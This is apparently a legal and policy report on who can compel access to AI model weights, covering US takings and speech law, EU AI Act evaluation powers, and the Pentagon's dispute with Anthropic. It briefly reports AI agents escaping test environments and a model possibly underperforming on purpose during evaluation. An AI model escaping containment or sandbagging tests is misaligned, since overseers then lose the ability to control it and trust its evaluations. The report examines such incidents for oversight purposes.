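The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about a pesticide maker that had to submit secret test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its products. The Supreme Court divided the data by date, as the Ninth Circuit recounts:

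- Before 1972, the law didn't mention disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and was in a heavily regulated industry, so disclosing this data took nothing from it.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Disclosing data from this period could be a taking.
- After 1978, the law openly allowed the agency to disclose health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto knew this when it submitted the data and received permission to sell in return, so disclosure was not a taking.

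Prior notice matters because a court asks what the owner could reasonably have expected when it handed over the secret. The court also considers the economic harm and the character of the government's action. In the Oregon case, all three judges rejected the drug companies' property claim. Oregon's law protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure, so the companies knew the risk. The state had never used that exception, although the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, according to their trade association.

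AB 2013 gave companies notice in 2024 but covers models released since 2022, so xAI can argue that it collected some of its data before it had any warning. California can compare that data to Monsanto's pre-1972 submissions, which had no promise of secrecy either. But the Supreme Court relied partly on the long history of pesticide regulation, and AI has no comparable history. This seems to be xAI's best property argument. The Supreme Court petition in the drug case also raises the question of whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*. Even if xAI wins, it may get only money, because the Court held in *Monsanto* that an owner who can sue for compensation generally can't get an injunction against a taking.

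The wording of a registry law could matter as much to Larkfield as the size of the file. If the law requires a copy of the weights and guarantees its secrecy, but the government later publishes it, Larkfield has a strong claim like Monsanto's for 1972 to 1978. If the law states that officials may publish the copy, Larkfield's claim is much weaker for any model it submits afterwards. Registering a hash avoids the problem because a hash reveals nothing a competitor could use. If a hacker stole the weights from the registry, that probably wouldn't count as a taking, since the government wouldn't have chosen to disclose them. Compensation would be a poor substitute for custody because it can't make published weights secret again.

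### Are weights speech?

xAI's case is about sentences that describe training data, which are clearly speech. It is less clear whether the weights themselves are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent. In other fields, courts have required licensing systems for speech to have short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and those would be useful to a developer even if weights turned out not to be speech.

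The argument that weights are speech starts from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a Berkeley student who wanted to publish his encryption program's source code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never finished, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. If code is speech, the argument goes, a law against distributing weights is censorship. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this kind of objection to safety laws "quite weak", although its authors disagree about the merits of regulation.

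Another article in Lawfare argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They read *Bernstein* as ruling out protection for object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, but the 1999 panel left that question open.

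The comparison with object code is persuasive, because nobody can read trillions of numbers as a message. But some people study weights to learn how models work, so a person who publishes weights for researchers has a better speech claim than Larkfield, which shows its weights to nobody.

Whether model weights are speech would matter a lot to someone the government had forbidden to publish them, but much less to a developer resisting a subpoena. Courts routinely order people to produce letters and diaries even though these are speech.

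### Proving a fact without revealing its basis

If California let developers prove some facts about their data instead of describing it, Larkfield would make a private table with a row for each dataset, listing its source, licence, size and collection dates. It would then publish a salted Merkle root of the table. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show that the datasets contain between 10 and 20 billion data points in total, or that Larkfield has marked no dataset as containing personal information.

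This would weaken xAI's kind of property claim considerably, because competitors would learn the total but not the rows behind it. It wouldn't help when the required fact is itself the secret. AB 2013 requires disclosure of the sources or owners of the datasets, and Larkfield can't disclose these publicly and also keep them secret. Even a yes-or-no answer can be valuable to competitors, for example if it reveals that a successful model was trained partly on synthetic data.

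The speech claim would change less, since the state would still be making Larkfield publish a statement. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit noted that the drug companies had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the First Amendment analysis. A law that accepted proofs would be narrower, which would help California under strict scrutiny. But xAI could argue that California didn't need AB 2013 to make it name its sources, because the state could have asked for a proof instead. That argument would be weaker under the middle test, which requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

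If California required proofs, it would also have to define its terms, which would address xAI's complaint that the law is vague. A person can write a summary without deciding whether a data point is a word, a page or a whole book, but a program that counts data points needs a definition.

As with a registered model file, an auditor would still have to check that Larkfield's table was accurate, but could do so confidentially and publish a short signed result. This would give a regulator more reliable facts than AB 2013's unchecked summaries, but give the illustrator less information about where a model's pictures came from.

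## The European Commission's power to examine models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand the records behind a developer's claims and then access to the model itself. California's AB 2013, by contrast, relies on summaries that nobody has to check. The Commission's AI Office exercises the EU powers, which apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU.

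The Commission's rules have expressly mentioned access to weights since the summer of 2026, but they don't say whether the Commission may take a copy. So far it has only asked questions. It probably needs to examine the internals of the most capable models, but it could do that on the developer's premises, and it would be better off not holding a copy.

### From documents to the model

Suppose Larkfield offers its model in the EU. The Commission can go through four steps:

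1. It asks for the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires Larkfield to keep.
2. It asks for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers both kinds of request, which must state their purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
3. It evaluates the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can request access through APIs (interfaces that let other software use the model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
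4. It fines Larkfield for refusing access, withholding information or giving misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €10 billion, Larkfield could face a fine of €300 million.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. The Act only partly supports this. When checking whether Larkfield has complied with its duties, the AI Office can evaluate the model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. But when investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger on a very large scale, it can evaluate the model without gathering information first. In both cases it must first consult a board of national representatives. A preliminary "structured dialogue" with the developer is optional.

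In addition to imposing fines, the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What the Commission has used so far

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

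However, the amended Act also lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A chatbot that runs on Larkfield's model would be such a system. An inspection of the chatbot could therefore bring officials into a building that holds the weights, even though Article 92 doesn't mention entering premises.

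The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the model and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

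Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and under it the developer "shall supply" the information. Euractiv reports that a company that does not respond would risk a fine only after a second request. The Commission may intend to proceed that way, but Articles 91 and 101 do not require a second request.

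On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

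There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to demand access to any model. Before its powers took effect, it could examine a model only if the company agreed. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model hadn't led to an agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

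### Whether access means a copy

Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the European Commission's detailed rules do, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules, which took effect on August 10, access may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. It may also extend to everything the developer's own employees can access.

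CCIA Europe objected that a draft of this list went well beyond the wording of Article 92. A court could strike down rules that exceed the Act, but the objection seems weak when applied to weights, because Article 92 grants access to the "model" and it is hard to see what a model would be without its weights. Even BSA (2026), a software industry group that opposes giving outsiders the weights, called the wording "deliberately open-ended".

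Whether the Commission could demand a copy is less clear. The rules refer only to "access" to weights and neither require nor forbid a transfer. Each decision must specify the technical means and conditions, so the Commission could try to specify a copy. Larkfield could object that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, and that the Act lets authorities request only strictly necessary data. If officials can run the same tests on Larkfield's servers, a copy would be hard to justify. The rules are probably best read as letting the Commission inspect the weights as closely as it needs to, but not normally take them away. No court appears to have ruled on this.

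BSA also worried that officials might alter a live model, because the rules let them "modify" its state. Larkfield could avoid this by giving them a separate running copy inside its own data centre. The officials could then change the copy's hidden instructions or retrain it without affecting customers.

### Who else may see the secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data once it is no longer needed for the purpose they obtained it for. Weights should count as trade secrets under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive as long as they are valuable because they are secret and their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. But the directive doesn't let a company refuse a lawful demand from a public authority. It mainly helps against people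 who misuse the secret after the company has disclosed it.

Article 78 still allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The Commission may also exchange information with national authorities and issue warnings. A journalist can request documents under the EU's freedom-of-information rules, but the Commission can normally refuse to protect commercial interests.

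Larkfield's documents could also reach a rival through the Commission's case file. Suppose the Commission is considering fining the rival and the file contains some of these documents. The rival gets a redacted version of any document that the Commission relies on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, but they may not pass the contents on to the rival. This resembles the "attorneys' eyes only" level in American protective orders. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, and the weights would be an obvious candidate.

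Larkfield has to identify its secrets and justify each claim of confidentiality if asked, or the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose something anyway, Larkfield has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing it. CCIA Europe considered one week too short when many documents are in dispute, and that criticism seems fair.

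Before fining Larkfield, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response, up from 14 in the draft rules. Larkfield can submit up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but the final rules provide neither.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Larkfield could also challenge an access decision in court, but a lawsuit wouldn't automatically suspend it. If the Commission had already taken a copy, winning the case a year later wouldn't restore exclusivity, so Larkfield would need to ask the court for an urgent order before handing anything over.

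### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call or directly from its scientific panel, which has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. When it assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, pointed out that the EU's medicines agency looks back three years. But because there are so few experts, Uuk would let them move straight from industry until August 2028.

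Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft did not reflect the Act's cybersecurity rules or require experts to delete data. The final version applies Article 78's duties to experts, so they must delete weights, transcripts and other data once the work no longer requires them. The final version also lets developers raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications.

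The rules set no deadline for deletion and no method for checking it. Experts also remember what they have seen, and the rules don't stop the same person from evaluating competing companies. Experts should therefore work on the developer's machines and take away only their findings.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

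Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The recommended protections for unreleased weights include encryption, protected hardware where appropriate, and an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

The Code also calls for qualified outsiders to evaluate signatories' models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told ECO that the Act itself obliges companies to use outside experts for very capable models. Her statement goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluations but not outside evaluators. The Code doesn't require companies to give evaluators the weights. BSA notes that the Code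 permits access through an API, on the developer's premises or through secure hardware.

Signatories keep detailed records of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. This requirement is much stricter than the rule on stolen weights in California's SB 53.

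An outsider could check some of these commitments with the methods in earlier sections. The Code doesn't prescribe the checks below, which are inferences.

| Commitment | Possible check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Register of places that store weights | Visit the sites and compare the files' hashes | Someone leaves a copy off the register |
| Encrypted storage | Inspect the storage system | An unencrypted copy exists elsewhere |
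| Protected hardware | Ask the chips for signed attestations | The hardware has a flaw, or the maker signs a false statement |
| Outside evaluation | Ask the evaluator to sign the result together with the model's hash | The test was poor |
| Ten years of records | Publish a salted commitment to each record when writing it, and open it on request | The record was false from the start |
| Report of stolen weights | Compare the report with access and network logs | The company never noticed the theft |

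The commitment to keep records would be the easiest to verify. Larkfield could publish one Merkle root a month for all its new safety records, and the Commission could later check that a document from 2026 hadn't changed.

However, the Code doesn't appear to require signatories to keep the weights. The Commission normally has five years to fine a company, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time spent in court. It might want to test a model long after Larkfield has retired it. Ten years of records would be a poor substitute for the model, so the Code should also ask signatories to keep the weights and regularly prove that they still have them.

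### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code. The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids governments from making disclosure of the code a condition of selling software, and also protects algorithms expressed in the code. The EU's agreements with Japan and Britain have similar clauses. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, so these clauses don't help OpenAI or Anthropic against the Commission. A British developer couldn't enforce the EU–UK clause in court either, because that agreement gives rights to governments, not companies.

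The clauses also have exceptions for regulators. Under the USMCA, a regulator or court can order a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The EU–UK agreement has an exception for courts and competition authorities, and another for regulators that protect the public safety of users online. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't fit the second exception well, since most of the people in danger wouldn't be users. The EU could probably rely instead on the agreement's general exceptions for public security and health.

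None of these clauses mentions weights. Weights come from training rather than from programmers, and the Commission's rules list "source code" and "model weights" separately, which suggests they are different. A developer could argue that the clauses exist to protect valuable secrets from forced transfer and should therefore cover weights, but this goes far beyond their wording. On the literal reading, Britain could demand a model's weights from the French company Mistral without breaching the source-code clause. Governments that want to protect weights should name them in future agreements, with an exception for supervised safety tests.

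### The danger of a regulator holding secrets

BSA argued that weights are targets for foreign states and organised crime, and that forcing developers to share them contradicts the strict custody that regulators otherwise demand. It also warned that other countries with weaker security or hostile aims could cite the EU's example. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an obvious interest in limiting access, but these are good arguments against handing over a copy. A government server that held the weights of several leading models would be a more valuable target for spies than any one developer's server. The Decoder reported that Regnier gave no specifics when Politico asked in 2026 how the Commission would secure access to such a model.

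The argument for access is that a regulator can't check a developer's description just by reading it. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen said in November 2026 that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a full picture, and that companies sometimes didn't seem to know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen was talking about incident reports, not weights, but a developer's account of its own tests has the same weakness. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* argues more broadly that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

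In his feedback on the draft rules, Uuk argued that testing through an ordinary API misses some risks. He cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. This is a good argument for deeper access but a weaker one for access to weights, because Uuk says METR needed the model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI could have shown it without handing over the weights. Other tests do need the weights, such as retraining a model to bring out abilities it may be hiding, but Larkfield could let officials run them on the company's machines. Audits inside protected hardware would be another option.

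The Commission's power to have logging switched off complicates this arrangement. Like any evaluator, the Commission has a legitimate reason to hide its tests from the developer. But BSA objected that without logs, a developer can't verify that officials used their access only for the evaluation. Larkfield also couldn't assure a treaty inspector that no copy had left while logging was off. The final rules are narrower than the draft and allow the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

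Larkfield could protect the weights without recording the tests by limiting how much data can leave the room. If officials could take away at most 1 gigabyte, they could leave with about 250 million tokens of results but only 0.05% of the 2-terabyte model. As at a declared data centre, the limit wouldn't stop hidden drives or leaked decryption keys, so Larkfield would have to guard against those separately. The Commission could accept such a limit under its current rules if it didn't materially impede the evaluation.

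## The US government's demands on Anthropic

The US government has no single statute giving it powers over AI models, as the European Commission does, but in 2026 it put more pressure on Anthropic than the Commission has yet put on any developer. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its Claude models without restrictions, then designated the company a security risk. Three months later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to two new models.

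None of the known demands was for a copy of Claude's weights. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but that law probably doesn't let the government take a copy. The government's case would be stronger against a developer whose model already runs on government systems. The official processes for examining a model before release are voluntary, at least on paper.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

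American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

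On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused and said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

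Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On March 3 he made formal designations under two statutes. The next morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

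### Where the government's Claude ran

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. Under an earlier arrangement, Claude ran inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud, in systems cleared for information up to "secret". Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

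After that, Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each one, and the monitoring software can't block anything. The company also can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. In an April court filing, it said it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two restrictions were therefore only promises in a contract. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

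The lawsuits didn't address the consequences of this for custody. If Larkfield supplied its model on the same terms, a copy of its weights would be on a classified system that Larkfield couldn't inspect, and a treaty inspector probably couldn't either. Protected hardware might stop officials from reading the weights, but it isn't publicly known whether Claude Gov relies on it.

Larkfield would have the same problem when the contract ended. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but Anthropic has no technical way to confirm that every copy is gone. A proof of retrievability wouldn't help, because it can't show that someone has deleted a file.

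### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system.

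The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk notes that the department can still change suppliers by lawful means.

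The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, instead upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on September 25. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that manipulation doesn't require bad intent, so training a model to refuse certain tasks can count, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, and that a defence system relying on Claude might then "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign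 sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request, warning that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed it on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three rulings for the executive since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20, and the designation remains in force. Anthropic has a permanent injunction in the California case, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*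 reported no further action in that case.

The rulings differ more on the law than on the technology. Lin was right that Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it does decide how the next one will behave, as Katsas pointed out. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit relied on such refusals and on the theoretical possibility of updates. But any developer can train a model to refuse requests, and the Pentagon can test each new version before using it, so the designation is hard to justify as a security measure, even if the statute's wording allows it.

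Attestation could have addressed Michael's fear of tampering, though this is an inference and neither court discussed it. If protected hardware had reported the model's hash each time the model loaded, the Pentagon could have confirmed that nobody had swapped the weights since its own tests. But a matching hash wouldn't have shown that the model would obey every order.

### Four kinds of compulsion

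The government can compel a developer to supply a service, change a model, hand over the weights or withhold a model. These demands affect custody very differently.

| Demand | Example from 2026 | Effect on custody of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a service | Provide Claude for "all lawful uses" | None, if the model stays where it already runs |
| Change a model | Possibly part of the threat to remove Claude's safeguards | The changed model has a new hash and is another file to guard |
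| Hand over weights | None known | Exclusivity depends on the government's security too |
| Withhold a model | Keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals | None, though the developer loses customers |

It's unclear whether the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic do more than supply a service. Anthropic could have met the demand for "all lawful uses" by deleting two clauses from a contract. But if Claude had then refused a lawful order because of its training, the Pentagon might have asked for a version without that training. That would be a much bigger demand on a developer, because a model trained to refuse nothing would be more dangerous if stolen.

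### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches weights

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, gives the president two main powers over private suppliers. He can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other orders, and he can "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

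The government doesn't appear to have carried out its threat, so no court has had to decide how the Act applies to Claude. The arguments below are inferences from the Act, its regulations and older cases.

Government lawyers would start from the Act's broad definition of materials, which includes products and technical information about using them. Weights could plausibly be either. The lawyers could add that courts usually defer to the president on defence, and that Anthropic already provides its model to the Pentagon or its contractors. On this view, an order for a readable copy would only change the terms on which Anthropic supplies the model.

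Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic sells access to Claude, not copies of the model's weights. The regulations also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, which might have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon's original demand. But Anthropic negotiates special terms with the Pentagon, so it would have to show which terms are regular. The government could also rewrite the regulations.

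The Act's history also favours the developer. The 1950 version had a separate title that let the president requisition property, which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953. That title would have been largely unnecessary if the power to allocate materials already included a power to take them. In 1952, the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Allocation means sharing out scarce goods. Computing capacity is scarce, so the government could reasonably ask Larkfield to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. A copy of the weights isn't scarce in that sense, because making one doesn't reduce anyone else's supply.

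The developer seems to have the stronger case on the weights. An order to supply an existing service is the most natural use of the Act. An order to retrain a model is harder to defend because it would require a product the company doesn't make, and it could also raise a free-speech objection. An order for the weights would be weakest against a developer that keeps them entirely on its own machines. Larkfield should therefore state in any defence contract that it is supplying use of a model, not a copy of the weights.

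Another part of the Act lets the president demand information and inspect a company's records and property when necessary to administer the Act. In 2023, the Biden administration relied on the Act for an order that made developers report who possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Under the Act, an official who asked to inspect Larkfield's vault would probably have a better case than one who asked to take a drive away. The Act generally forbids officials to publish confidential information they obtain through these demands and inspections.

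### The order to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Reports followed that users could get around the safeguards and find ways to attack computer systems. Within days of the release, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the models. Mondaq (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and describes the action as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

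Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone on June 12. On June 26, the government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Mondaq reported that Fable 5 then became widely available again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved cybersecurity work. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

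The order didn't require Anthropic to move or disclose the weights. It worked because customers reach the models through machines that Anthropic controls. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 worldwide at short notice, but it couldn't have done the same to Claude Gov, and nobody can turn off a model worldwide if anyone can download its weights.

A similar order could still affect custody inside a company. American export rules often treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the person is in the United States. If an order covered the weights as well as the service, Larkfield might have to lock out some of its own engineers, possibly including those who guard the weights. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 restricting exports of the most advanced closed weights, but announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

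The episode also led Anthropic to change its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey a narrower order next time. Those records would be a new kind of sensitive data that a court or agency could demand.

### Pre-release tests and outside auditors

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for cyber and other national-security risks. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs the tests.

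This may not be fully voluntary, since a developer that knows the government can block a launch in 90 minutes has a strong reason to volunteer. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model even though Anthropic had given the government an early look at it and worked with officials on the risks. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

The White House says it finalised the testing framework on August 1 but has described it only in general terms, so it's unclear whether "access" can include the weights. For most tests of hacking ability, officials would need only a version of the model with its safeguards off. Larkfield could provide that version on its own servers or in protected hardware, and should offer to do so before anyone asks for a copy.

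Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the auditors will start before the standards exist. It would make sense for those standards to include a register of every copy of the weights, like the one the EU's code of practice recommends. The auditors' files may be open to subpoenas, as an evaluator's are.

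The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes much further. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to provide the materials the department requested, which "may include" source code, training data and model weights. A company that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway.

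The bill would remove most of the doubt about whether the government can demand weights. The department would still need to show that the weights were necessary for the programme, but a developer couldn't argue that Congress hadn't considered them. The Energy Department runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories and is used to guarding secrets, so it would be a better custodian than most agencies, but the bill would be safer if it required officials to test models on the developer's premises whenever that was enough. The bill doesn't appear to have left the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

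### Secrets in an agency's files

Once an agency has a document, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from outside the government. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and provided it under an assurance of secrecy. Weights should meet that test easily. Officials who release trade secrets without legal authority can also face criminal charges.

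Evaluation data is less safe. If Larkfield gives an agency its own test results, the exemption should cover them. If the agency runs the test itself, the scores are the government's information, so the exemption may protect only the parts that reveal something Larkfield supplied. The agency could still withhold the scores under another exemption, for example if they are classified, but the developer's trade-secret rights may not cover them.

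An agency that thinks it may have to release a company's secrets normally has to warn the company, which can object and then sue to stop the release. But the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't apply to Congress, so a committee could ask for the same information.

On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the same law. It wants to know what the testing framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The lawsuit appears to still be pending.

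The request seems reasonable and poses little danger to custody, because the government can explain its own legal powers without revealing any trade secrets in developers' answers. Publishing the rules would also help developers like Larkfield, which can't tell whether an official is entitled to ask for its weights until it knows what the framework allows.

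## Encrypted weights and orders to hand over the key

If Larkfield keeps its weights encrypted, an official who takes the drive still needs the key. Some newer designs release the key only to approved hardware, so no employee ever sees it. A developer might hope that such a design would let it truthfully tell a court that it can't hand over the key.

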